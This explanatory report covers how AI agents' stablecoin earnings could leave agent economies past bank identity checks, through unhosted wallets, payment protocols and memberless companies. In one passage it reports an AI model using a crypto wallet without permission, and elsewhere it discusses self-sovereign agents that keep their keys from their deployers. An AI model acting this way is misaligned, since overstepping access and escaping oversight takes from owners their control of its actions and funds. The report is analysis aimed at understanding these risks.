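# Identity checks, stablecoins and agent payment protocols as exits from AI agent economies

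## Agent economies and the points where money leaves them

An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can plan a task, use other software and act without a person approving each step. Agents have begun to pay for what they need during a task. A developer puts money into an agent's wallet, and the agent buys computing power, live web data or a security check of its code, often from another piece of software.

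Much of the worry about agent economies concerns their contact with the human economy. Banks can limit that contact because they must verify who their customers are, a duty known as know your customer (KYC), and a program has no identity documents. But dollars also circulate as tokens on blockchains, called stablecoins, which a program can hold and send without an identity check. The effect of a bank's check therefore depends on what the money can do before it reaches a bank.

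### Origin and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) offers a framework for describing this boundary. It calls an agent economy a "sandbox economy", after the programmers' word for a closed environment where software can run without damaging anything outside. It sorts these economies by their origin and boundary.

People build an intentional agent economy for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, while an emergent one arises as a by-product of many people adopting agents for their own reasons. Agent economies also vary in permeability, which is how far events inside them can affect the human economy and vice versa. Either kind can be open or closed: a laboratory could deliberately build a market that is wide open to the outside, and a fairly closed market could arise by accident, for instance if people and agents found it awkward to pay one another. A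 bank's identity check might have that effect, although nobody designed it to contain AI agents.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, an agent economy will emerge without deliberate design and have a very permeable boundary. They note that if the boundary were completely permeable, this would be the same as agents taking part in the human economy. Events since then fit at least their expectation about how the economy would originate. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, observes that when regulators wrote the rules for cryptocurrency, they did not anticipate software making financial transactions with no human involved. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes of a meeting held that June, records that developers are building the infrastructure for machine payments largely outside the reach of payments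 regulation.

Permeability matters because failures in an agent economy can spread to the human one. The standard warning is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that researchers attribute largely to automated trading programs reacting to one another. A similar crash in a permeable agent economy could reach pensions and payrolls, whereas in a sealed one it would hurt only agents' balances. If agents take over work that people used to do for pay, the human economy also changes, even if no money crosses the boundary.

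Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless", because people run agents to get things done outside it, such as booking a holiday or planning an experiment. Even if agents traded in their own currency, its holders would want to exchange it for computing time or a budget to act in the real world. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a later paper by largely the same group (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls this the leakage problem, in which the channels that make the market valuable can also let harm out. It proposes a boundary with a limited number of monitored channels, a human check on financial transactions before they take effect outside, and a cryptographic identifier for each agent, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The group concedes that human reviewers may not keep up with the volume. Under this scheme, owners show identification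 when their agents enter the market, whereas in ordinary finance the bank or exchange asks for it, which for money earned inside the market means when it leaves.

The permeability of an agent economy depends on the choices of many people and firms, and no single actor can set it. A bank that turns agents away changes what its own customers can do, but every other bank, exchange and merchant can still decide otherwise. Tightening the boundary is therefore a collective action problem, and Tomašev and colleagues think the difficulty of coordinating is a large part of why a permeable economy is the likely outcome.

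### Bank accounts, stablecoins and wallets

A bank account is a record of what a bank owes a named customer, and the bank moves the money when that customer tells it to. A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly to record how many tokens each address holds. An address is a string of characters with no name attached.

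A private key, a secret number that software uses to sign transfers out of an address, takes the place of the named customer. The network checks the signature but not the identity of the signer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that possession of the key gives control of the funds, whereas a bank account depends on a verified identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey, lists irreversible payments and the ability to open accounts and send money without registration among the features of cryptocurrency that matter most for AI.

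A wallet is the software or device that keeps the keys. In a hosted wallet, a service provider, often an exchange, holds the keys for the user. In an unhosted wallet, only the user controls them. According to the Clifford Chance notes, regulated providers of hosted wallets in the European Union have identification and anti-money-laundering (AML) duties equivalent to a bank's. AML rules require providers to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones.

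With an agent, it is not always obvious who "the user" is. A developer who sets up an unhosted wallet for an agent can keep a copy of the key and empty the wallet at any time. But *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run inside a protected area of a processor, where they generate and seal a key that even the person who deployed them cannot extract. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, extends the term "digital wallet" to cover delegated payment credentials, such as permission to charge somebody's card. Unlike a blockchain wallet, such a credential exists only where a person or company already has an account.

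An on-ramp is a service that converts bank money into crypto, and an off-ramp converts crypto into bank money. Many exchanges offer both.

Controlling a key is not the same as legally owning the money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) starts from the premise that today's agents have no legal identity, cannot hold assets and cannot receive payments directly. That is broadly right about legal ownership but wrong about what software can do, because an agent with a key can receive tokens and send them on, whoever legally owns them.

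### Ten thousand dollars in an agent's wallet

Suppose an agent collects public data, cleans it and sells it to other agents, who pay in stablecoins. After some months its unhosted wallet holds $10,000. Markets where this could happen already exist. Allen and colleagues list eleven blockchain-based markets for data and AI models, including one built for sensors and vehicles to sell small packets of data directly to other machines.

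The sum is large by present standards. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, on x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request, typically in stablecoins. On one blockchain, Base, x402 had handled roughly 1,500 payments in total by the middle of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 the total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The data seller would have needed 100,000 sales at ten cents each to earn the same sum.

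A running total can only rise, though, and other figures suggest less activity. A presentation at the June 2026 roundtable reported that x402 volumes had fallen materially, which raised the question of whether incentive schemes had produced the early numbers. Bitquery, another blockchain data company, estimated that agents on Base and a second blockchain, Polygon, moved only about $57,000 in total in August 2026. The example's $10,000 would be more than a sixth of that month's trade. The data seller therefore illustrates what an agent would face if it were more successful than a typical agent of 2026.

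If the agent spends its earnings on a code check from another agent, the money stays inside the agent economy and the next holder faces the same question. An exit point is a place where value earned or held inside an agent economy becomes usable outside it, through either a conversion or a direct purchase. In a conversion, usually through a financial business, somebody pays bank money for the tokens, and that money can be spent like any other bank balance. In a direct purchase, the agent gives tokens to a non-financial seller in exchange for server time, a parcel or an hour of somebody's work, and bank money need not be involved.

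For the $10,000 the possible routes are these:

| Route | What the money becomes | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Sale on an exchange and withdrawal to a bank account | Bank money | The off-ramp, then a bank |
| Redemption with the company that issued the stablecoin | Bank money | The issuer, then a bank |
| Private sale to another person or firm | Bank money or cash | The buyer |
| Payment inside a web request, through x402 | Computing power, data, online services | The online seller |
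| Purchase under a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy and on what terms | Goods and services | The merchant and the payment firms involved |
| Plain transfer of stablecoins to a shop or a contractor | Goods, services, human labour | The shop or the worker |

Mandates have developed mainly around cards and bank accounts, but *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) notes that the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google and a group of payment companies introduced, also allows for stablecoins. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. The table omits transfers from an agent to its owner's unhosted wallet because they only change who holds the tokens, and the owner then has much the same routes out to choose from.

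### Who stands behind the agent

An identity check is meant to identify a person or company, so its result depends on the agent's principal, the person or company the agent acts for. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents under human control, divides the literature into two models: autonomous agents with their own wallets, and delegated agents that are legally accountable extensions of a particular human. This division omits delegated agents whose human stays hidden, which are a separate case for an identity check.

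Agents used in business ordinarily have an identified principal. If a data company runs the agent in the example, the $10,000 is company revenue and goes into the company's existing bank account. The bank has already checked the company and doesn't need to check the software. But knowing the principal does not settle whether the agent had authority to act. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model whose task in June 2026 was to update a crypto trading app. After failing to get free tokens for a test, the model used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value, and there was no doubt whose model it was. The law on agents' authority is also unsettled. Participants at the roundtable complained that there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority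 to an AI agent, and they discussed what should happen when an agent with a £200 limit finds the right product at £202.

A hidden principal instructs an agent and takes the proceeds, but outsiders cannot connect that person with the agent. An unhosted wallet hides its owner by default because its address carries no name, and most owners who leave it that way need not have anything to hide. Agents with hidden principals are technically possible and probably exist, but it is unclear how many there are. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, an unsigned data site, could name the agent behind only 584 of the 39,843 paying addresses in its records, about 1.5%. This is weak evidence of concealment, since many of the other addresses may belong to firms that never labelled them, or may not be agents at all. Even a named agent may have an unknown principal. If the data seller's owner is hiding,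 that person would want to use the $10,000 without being identified, as some bank customers did long before agents existed.

An agent that no one directs is the hardest case to find. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources for its own operation and acts without continuing human participation. They describe a ladder towards it. On the lowest rung a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing power. The next rung has a financial condition:

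E[R] ≥ C_op

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C_op is its operating cost over the same period, which covers running the model, paying for tools and cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that sells data and earns $10,000 after costs meets this condition, but whoever controls its server can still switch it off. At higher levels, the agent can keep itself running across several providers, and at the highest level it also adapts its methods as conditions change.

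Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, though they considered them a near-term possibility. To explain why there were none, they cited, among other reasons, a 2.5% success rate on freelance-style jobs. That figure comes from a benchmark published in 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents can earn at the end of 2026.

Partial versions exist. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep and produce successor agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, some lines survive and others die out. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* describes an agent called Truth Terminal, which received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted it until the holding was worth over $1 million. Neither example shows that humans are no longer involved.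 Even the "sovereign" agents in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* have a principal who holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the surplus, and the paper speculates about what happens to the agents when that person dies.

An agent could therefore become undirected because its owner died or lost interest while the sales continued, without any escape. The $10,000 would then sit in a wallet with no person for a bank to identify or send a transfer to. The agent would still need server time, which it could pay for in stablecoins wherever a provider accepted them.

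## How banks check identity and why an AI agent fails the check

A US bank could not accept the data-selling agent as a customer, however much the agent had earned. Every step of account opening assumes the applicant is a person or an organisation with legal standing.

### Opening an account at a US bank

Federal law requires a bank to have a written customer identification program as part of its anti-money-laundering (AML) work. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. A US customer must give a taxpayer number, while a foreign customer can give a passport number. A company's address must be a physical location, such as its main office.

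The bank then verifies these details. It can look at documents, such as an individual's driving licence or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also compare the details with a credit bureau's records or a public database, or ask another bank for a reference. The bank needs only "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". Its procedures must also cover when to refuse or close an account if verification fails, what the customer may do with the account while verification is under way, and when to report the matter to the authorities.

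US banks may finish verifying a customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. EU law normally requires banks to finish before opening the account, and a bank that opens it earlier must ordinarily block transactions until the check is complete. An applicant with a false identity therefore has a better chance of using a US account than an EU one before the bank notices.

Within a similar period, the US bank must check whether the customer is on government lists of known or suspected terrorists. It must keep the customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, so that investigators can still identify who held it.

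When a company opens an account, a separate Treasury rule also requires the bank to identify its beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. The bank must record everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The bank therefore needs at least one human name even if nobody owns as much as 25%. Some banks ask for more. Chase's *#1 Choice for Small Business Banking* says that all members (owners) or all managers of a limited liability company (LLC) must be present at account opening.

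After the account opens, the bank must monitor it for suspicious transactions. According to the eCFR, it must also keep customer information up to date "on a risk basis", which means more often for customers it considers risky. If activity involving $5,000 or more looks suspicious, the bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

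### Why an agent cannot be the customer

An agent has no date of birth, taxpayer number or place of business. Even with a convincing passport, it would not be a customer, because the bank rule defines a customer as a person that opens an account. "Person" here means an individual or an organisation such as a corporation, partnership or trust, which excludes software.

Under the rule, if someone opens an account for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the individual who opens it is the customer. If a bank treated an agent like the club, the human who opened the account would be the customer. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the government's journal for new rules, uses the same definition of a customer for stablecoin issuers, which would have to identify the people who deal with them directly.

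Participants at the roundtable in Clifford Chance's notes observed that an AI agent, besides being unable to own assets, cannot enter contracts or bear liability in its own name. A bank that gave the agent an overdraft would have nobody to sue for repayment, and a prosecutor would have nobody to charge if the agent's earnings turned out to be stolen. If a blockchain records a stablecoin payment between two addresses and neither belongs to a legal person, the law does not recognise the payment, so the owner shown on the ledger might not be the legal owner of the $10,000.

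Some participants thought the debate about agents' identity was a distraction, because an agent is software like any other and can be identified by who owns the hardware it runs on. This works well for a company's purchasing agent, but less well for an agent that rents servers from several providers and whose owner is hidden or dead.

Congress created the identification duty to help investigators. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* traces the bank rule to section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks. The Federal Register proposal summarises the statute as requiring banks to have reasonable procedures for verifying identity, keeping records and checking terrorist lists. These procedures link the money to a responsible person but do not govern how that person gives instructions, and companies have long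 used payroll programs and automatic transfers to move money out of verified accounts.

The check therefore stops an AI agent only as a side effect, and only when no person or company is willing to be the bank's customer for it.

### Agents in their principals' accounts

The simplest way for an agent to use a bank is through its principal's existing account. *Scoop*, an October 2026 Axios report based largely on unnamed sources, described large US banks finding outside AI agents at work in customers' accounts (Mills, 2026). In most cases the customers had given the agents their login details. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* adds that this breaks the banks' terms of service. Using the account this way does not bypass the identification rule, because the bank verified the customer when the account opened.

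Banks have responded by limiting access. Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. According to Mills, however, many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. One executive said it was hard to tell an agent that a customer had authorised from one that had broken in. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Nobody has published a count, so the report is better evidence that banks are worried than of how common the practice is.

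Agents also complicate the monitoring that follows the identity check. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reports that two industry figures think banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. The American Banker opinion article *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* gives the example of an assistant that checks an account every day and moves anything over $2,000 into savings. A person would rarely do this so regularly, so a system that looks for departures from human habits may treat it as suspicious. The roundtable participants considered this a basic problem with no satisfactory solution yet, because the legitimate activity on an agent's account is automated. A bank that relaxes its alarms to accommodate agents may miss more laundering.

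Europe offers agents a more formal route to bank payments. Under EU and UK law, a licensed payment initiation service can start a payment from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. The roundtable participants thought that an agent making payments would fall under these rules, so its operator would need a licence or have to work through a firm that has one. EU and UK rules also require a bank to identify any person who acts on a customer's behalf and check that person's authority. Under the US rule, a bank must seek information about the individuals who control a company's account only if it judges the account risky and cannot verify the company by other means. A European bank therefore has a stronger reason to ask who operates an account, although the European requirement is written for persons and leaves unclear what the bank should do when the operator is software.

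Cards work in much the same way. If a company gives its agent the number of a virtual card with a $500 monthly limit, the shop receives an ordinary card payment and the company receives the bill. The limit restricts the agent's spending, but the company's bank would allow far more if the company raised the limit. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026), members of a US House committee questioned the stablecoin issuer Circle in September about the identity controls needed when software initiates a payment.

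### Who was verified when agents "opened" accounts

In the spring of 2026, two companies announced that AI agents could open bank accounts. The first was Meow, a US financial technology company that works through partner banks. Its launch announcement in April described agents that open and manage business accounts "on behalf of users". Some press coverage went further. The Miami Herald carried an article saying that banks had wanted a human to sign and that this lock "just came off". The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reported that no human had to initiate any action, but that by default agents could not move money on their own.

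Archetype, an investment firm that owns part of Meow, describes a test of the service in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026). The author typed one instruction, and an agent worked through the application until it reached the verification documents, which the human had to approve. Archetype says the agent is not the legal account holder. This concession is credible because an investor in Meow has good reason to emphasize what the agent did alone.

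Meow's own *Which business banking tools let an AI agent onboard itself* is stricter, saying founders must personally submit their business address, ownership details and tax numbers before any agent gets access. The two explanations differ on when a human gets involved, but in both the bank's customer is a verified person or company. In Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent*, the agent's role is to "help you complete" the identity checks, so the user is still the one who passes them. Afterwards, the user can give the agent read-only access, let it request payments for a human to approve, or let it spend freely.

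At the end of May, Meow extended the service to forming companies. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Meow's chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), promised that each agent could run its own LLC, with its own account and card. Arvanaghi did not explain whom the bank would verify for each new company. The beneficial-ownership rule applies to all of them, but an identified person could give twenty agents twenty companies and twenty accounts with much less paperwork than before.

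The second, bolder announcement came on 1 May, when a project called ClawBank said that its agent, Manfred, had formed a US company without any direct instruction. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that the agent also obtained an employer identification number (EIN), the taxpayer number for a business, and opened an insured bank account in the company's name. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, calls the event "category-creating". The public evidence is thin. JBizNews traces the claim to ClawBank's own post on X, which cited the registration of a company called Aineko LLC in Ohio.

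Tax rules make it very likely that a human was behind the application. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* says an EIN application must name a responsible party who controls the business and "must be a person, not an entity". An IRS manual adds that the online application requires that person's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number. BlockEden.xyz itself concludes that either ClawBank named a human, perhaps its developer Justice Conder, or the form was inaccurate. The same reasoning applies to the bank. ClawBank has not disclosed who the human was.

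According to JBizNews, Manfred claimed in its "manifesto" to have a bank account before the company existed. If that was true, the first account must have belonged to somebody else.

Similar headlines have continued to appear, such as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The product it covers, from the payments company Ant International, is actually a business account that agents can use under set permissions. No bank in any of these cases is known to have accepted software as its customer. The agents took over the paperwork and daily running of accounts, which makes it easier for people who can already pass the check to move money in and out of an agent economy.

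### A company with no people in it

A company is a legal person, so an agent acting through one might gain the legal standing it lacks. If humans own the company, this arrangement is ordinary business. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that it could also work without human owners.

In Bayern's proposal, someone forms an LLC, becomes its only member and adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal contract, that commits the company to follow software's decisions. The person then withdraws, and the company continues under the agreement with no members. The software now controls a legal person, the company, though it is still not one itself. The company could own the data seller's $10,000, sign contracts and go to court.

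One obstacle is that the uniform act on which many states base their LLC law dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, because the act does not list it among the provisions that members may not change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, argued in 2018 that this reading conflicts with LLC law as a whole. No court appears to have settled the question.

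Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's conclusion and considered it dangerous. In 2018, LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. Governments would struggle to stop them because they often do not know who controls the companies they register. A company banned in one place could also move its registration to another.

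Even if Bayern is right about company law, the company would still need a bank account. With no members, it has no 25% owner to report, but the bank must also record an individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company run only by software has no such individual, and naming someone without real control would be a false statement. The EIN application raises the same problem. Bayern's company could own the $10,000 but be unable to deposit it in a bank.

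This obstacle is strongest on the day the account opens. If the only human withdraws a year later, the bank's records become outdated, and a bank that updates them according to risk may not notice for a long time. The owner of an agent-run company could also die, leaving the software with a working account that the bank still links to a living person. The company would then be in the position Bayern describes without anyone having planned it, at least until the bank asked for new information or somebody settled the estate.

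The United States has largely stopped collecting the kind of public record of company owners that might catch such changes. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only certain foreign companies registered to do business there must still report. BlockEden.xyz lists the Act among Manfred's legal problems, but a company formed in Ohio is exempt. Banks still have a separate duty to identify owners, so a bank is often the first institution to ask which humans are behind an American company.

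The United Kingdom checks identity earlier, at the companies registry. A British company must have at least one human director and must report the people who have significant control over it. Since November 2025, the registry has been phasing in compulsory identity verification for both groups. An agent's company would therefore need an identified human before it approached a bank, although the registry, like the bank, could still be slow to find out that this person was no longer involved.

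### Borrowed, synthetic and forged identities

A hidden principal is more likely to use somebody else's identity than to use a company without people. The broadest official figures on identity misuse come from FinCEN. In a January 2024 analysis, it found that about 1.6 million of the reports financial institutions filed in 2021, or 42% of the total, concerned the misuse of identity. Those reports covered $212 billion of suspicious activity.

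These figures show that attacks on identity checks are very common, but they don't measure how often the checks fail. They include attempts that banks stopped and thefts from existing accounts, where the thief never had to pass an account-opening check. They leave out frauds that no bank noticed.

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into a person who does not exist. It is harder to detect than ordinary identity theft because no victim complains about a strange account. In a 2019 paper, the Federal Reserve repeated an estimate by ID Analytics that conventional fraud models fail to flag 85 to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. ID Analytics sold fraud detection, so it stood to gain if the problem looked large. Even a much lower figure would mean that a determined applicant could often find a bank that accepts a synthetic identity.

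Generative AI has made false documents cheaper to produce. In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) had been rising since 2023. It said criminals had altered or generated pictures for identity documents, and some had opened accounts and used them to launder money from other frauds. FinCEN did not say how many had succeeded. AI models themselves struggled to pass identity checks in tests of self-replication skills that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, but models have advanced so much since then that the result may no longer hold.

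The check is weakest against a real person who lends their identity, such as a money mule, who receives and passes on money for others. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that a coordinated operation in 2023 had identified 10,759 mules. A mule's documents can be genuine, so the bank has to rely on monitoring to notice that the money isn't the mule's. An undirected agent could pay a mule in stablecoins, as a human launderer could. The bank would then have a verified customer whom the authorities could hold responsible, but who might not know where the $10,000 came from.

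## How a stablecoin wallet lets software hold dollars

The data-selling agent needs a private key to receive and hold its earnings as stablecoins, and any computer can generate one. It needs a bank customer's help only to convert those earnings into bank money.

### Keys, addresses and transfers

On Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for stablecoins, a private key is a random number k between 1 and roughly 2²⁵⁶, which has 78 digits. Wallet software calculates two things from it:

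K = k × G

address = last 20 bytes of Keccak-256(K)

G is a point on a curve, the same for every user, and multiplying it by k means adding k copies of G together using the curve's addition rule. The result, K, is the public key. The money's security depends on it being impractical to calculate k from K. Keccak-256 is a hash function that turns any input into a 32-byte fingerprint.

*Ethereum accounts*, a guide on the ethereum.org website, notes that creating an account this way costs nothing. The agent's own computer does the calculation in a fraction of a second, without contacting the network. A bank would require a name, an address and a taxpayer number before issuing an account number, but the agent generates its own, so nobody can require these details first.

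A stablecoin wallet's dollars are recorded outside the wallet, in a token contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain that keeps a table of addresses and their balances. Most stablecoins on Ethereum follow the *ERC-20* standard (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), in which a basic transfer needs only a recipient's address and an amount and has no field for a name.

Suppose the data seller pays another agent $2 to check its code. The data seller's software writes an instruction to the token contract, adds a serial number so that nobody can submit the same instruction twice, and signs it with the private key. The network's computers use the signature to identify the address that sent the instruction. The contract checks that this address has at least $2, moves $2 from its balance to the recipient's, and publishes a record of the two addresses and the amount. The contract for USDC, a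 dollar stablecoin issued by the US company Circle, also rejects transfers from any address that Circle has blocked.

Sending stablecoins on Ethereum normally requires a small fee in ether, the network's own currency. An agent that holds only stablecoins might therefore be unable to spend them, but some wallet providers pay the fee for the agent.

The lack of an identity check is consistent with the international AML standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that AML duties generally fall on intermediaries, not on individuals who pay one another directly. A company that only supplies software for unhosted wallets does not count as an intermediary.

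### The life of one dollar

A dollar can pass through both a stablecoin's primary market, which covers dealings directly with the issuer, and its secondary market, which covers all later dealings between other holders.

A USDC token's path to an agent might start at an exchange with an account at Circle Mint, the service through which Circle creates and redeems USDC for institutional customers such as exchanges, banks and wallet providers. The exchange sends Circle a dollar from its bank account, and Circle creates one USDC at the exchange's address. Circle has checked the exchange's identity, as issuers do with their direct customers. The exchange then sells the token to a developer whose identity it has checked, and the developer sends it to an agent's unhosted wallet.

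After that the token can change hands any number of times. The agent buys data from the data seller, the data seller pays for a code check, and the code checker pays for server time. Each purchase changes two balances in the contract's table, and no business with a duty to identify anyone has to take part. The token does not expire, so these exchanges can continue for years.

A holder who wants bank money sells the token on an exchange, which checks the seller's identity and pays out a dollar. If the exchange has no use for the token, it returns the token to Circle, which destroys it and pays the exchange a dollar from its reserves.

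The exchange at the start knows the developer, and the exchange at the end knows the last holder, but neither has to know who held the token in between. Anyone can see those transfers on the blockchain, but only as addresses and amounts. The contract also records balances rather than individual tokens, so if the data seller has collected $10,000 from thousands of buyers and spends $2, the ledger doesn't show which buyer's $2 it was.

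The data seller could not normally redeem its $10,000 in USDC with Circle. According to FATF, issuers typically redeem only for their primary customers. Circle's *USDC Terms*, which apply outside the European Economic Area, distinguish holders with a Circle Mint account from everyone else, and the exchange Kraken warns its customers that they have no direct right to redeem USDC with Circle. To get bank money, the data seller would normally have to use an exchange or find a private buyer.

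FATF says that most illicit stablecoin activity happens in the secondary market, which shows that criminals seldom need to deal directly with an issuer. This alone does not show that the secondary market has a higher share of crime than usual, because most lawful activity must happen there too.

The stablecoin market was worth $316 billion in October 2025, according to FATF. Dollar-backed tokens made up about 92% of it. The market's size is a poor measure of how much agents use stablecoins, or even of how much stablecoins are used for payments. FATF cites an analysis by the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, which attributes the market's value mainly to trading in other cryptocurrencies.

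### Who can stop an agent's payment

An agent can use a wallet without holding its key. Who holds the key matters for permeability because it determines whether anyone can stop a payment before it reaches the blockchain.

In the simplest arrangement, the company that runs the agent holds the key. *Using MCP with Web3* (Delaroche, 2025), a Google Cloud guide, describes an agent of this kind. The user sends the agent some money, and the agent spends it without further approval until the money runs out. The company can refuse to sign a payment, but it could also misuse the money or lose it to a hacker. The user's main protection is to send only a small sum.

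For most purposes, Delaroche recommends that the agent only prepare each payment and leave the user to sign it. The user can then stop any payment, but has to be available to approve each one. This would suit an agent that makes one large purchase a week better than one that makes hundreds of ten-cent purchases a day.

A provider can also split the power to sign between itself and the user. Circle's *Agent Wallets* use two key shares, and Circle says it cannot move the money without the user's authorisation. Because a signature needs both shares, Circle can also block a payment by withholding its own. It checks every transfer against sanctions lists, and the user can add daily or monthly limits and a list of permitted addresses.

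Another method is to keep the key inside secure hardware, a protected part of a computer that runs a fixed program and that even the computer's administrators cannot enter. The US crypto exchange Coinbase does this in Amazon's data centres. According to an article published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and written by an AWS engineer and a Coinbase engineer, the developer signs a request, and the program checks that signature and any rules about the amount and destination before it signs the payment. Coinbase cannot read the key. However, according to Coinbase's *Security* page, the protected area has no outside network connection, so requests have to arrive through Coinbase's systems. Coinbase can refuse to pass a request on, which gives it much the same power as Circle.

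The agents in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* use similar hardware to opposite effect, keeping their keys from the people who deployed them. Secure hardware protects whatever program is inside it, so who can stop a payment depends on what that program allows and who controls access to it.

In a smart-contract wallet, the money belongs to an address that has no private key, and a program on the blockchain controls when the money can move. The owner gives the agent a key that works only under the program's rules. In wallets on TON, another blockchain, the owner can replace or revoke the agent's key and withdraw the money. The program can also set a spending limit, which the network enforces without help from any company. The ERC-20 standard includes a basic version, in which the owner of an address permits another address to withdraw up to a fixed amount. The owner can stop future payments by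 revoking the permission, but has no time to review a payment within the limit.

Finally, the agent can hold the key itself. Delaroche wrote in December 2025 that most tools for connecting agents to cryptocurrency were built for people who ran an agent on their own computer and gave it a private key. He recommended doing this only for tests. A user who runs the agent this way can still switch off the computer or move the money. If the agent runs on rented servers and nobody else has a copy of the key, only a server company could stop the agent from signing transactions, although the stablecoin's issuer could still freeze its address.

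### Coinbase's Agentic Wallets

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the company complained that agents had to wait for human approval whenever a task required money. The product gives agents a wallet for USDC and other tokens and keeps the key sealed in Coinbase's infrastructure.

Opening a Coinbase wallet requires an email address and the six-digit code sent to it. Coinbase's *Quickstart* mentions no name or identity document. A human may not have to enter the code, because Coinbase's *authenticate-wallet* instructions, written for agents, say an agent with access to email can sign in by itself. Circle's wallets use a similar login, but Circle's *Quickstart* warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in and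 change the spending limits.

The wallet has two versions, which let the agent do different things. One connects to AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools. Coinbase says that an agent using this version can pay only for services that use x402. It cannot send money to an address of its choice, add funds or change its limits. With the other version, which agents operate by typing commands, an agent can send USDC to any address and trade it for other tokens. The data seller could use that version to pay a contractor or move its earnings to an exchange.

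Users can cap each payment and the total for a session. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives the examples of $0.05 per payment and $5 per session. With those caps, the data seller would need 2,000 sessions to spend $10,000. The caps protect users from an agent that makes mistakes or falls for a scam, but because users set the caps, they do little to contain an agent whose user wants the money to move. They may also fail if the agent can read the user's email, since the user signs in to the wallet's settings with an emailed code.

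Coinbase screens transfers regardless of the limits the user has set. It says it checks all transfers against the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and blocks prohibited ones before they reach the blockchain. A second system blocks payments it rates as high-risk. These checks can catch an address that the authorities or Coinbase already know about, but they do not identify the owner of an unfamiliar one.

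Coinbase's product therefore combines features of hosted and unhosted wallets. The company can block a payment, as the provider of a hosted wallet could, but it does not ask customers to identify themselves when they open a wallet. It describes the wallet as non-custodial because the user controls it. Coinbase's *Non-Custodial Wallets* says users of such wallets can export their keys. An exported key also works in other software, where Coinbase's caps and screening do not apply.

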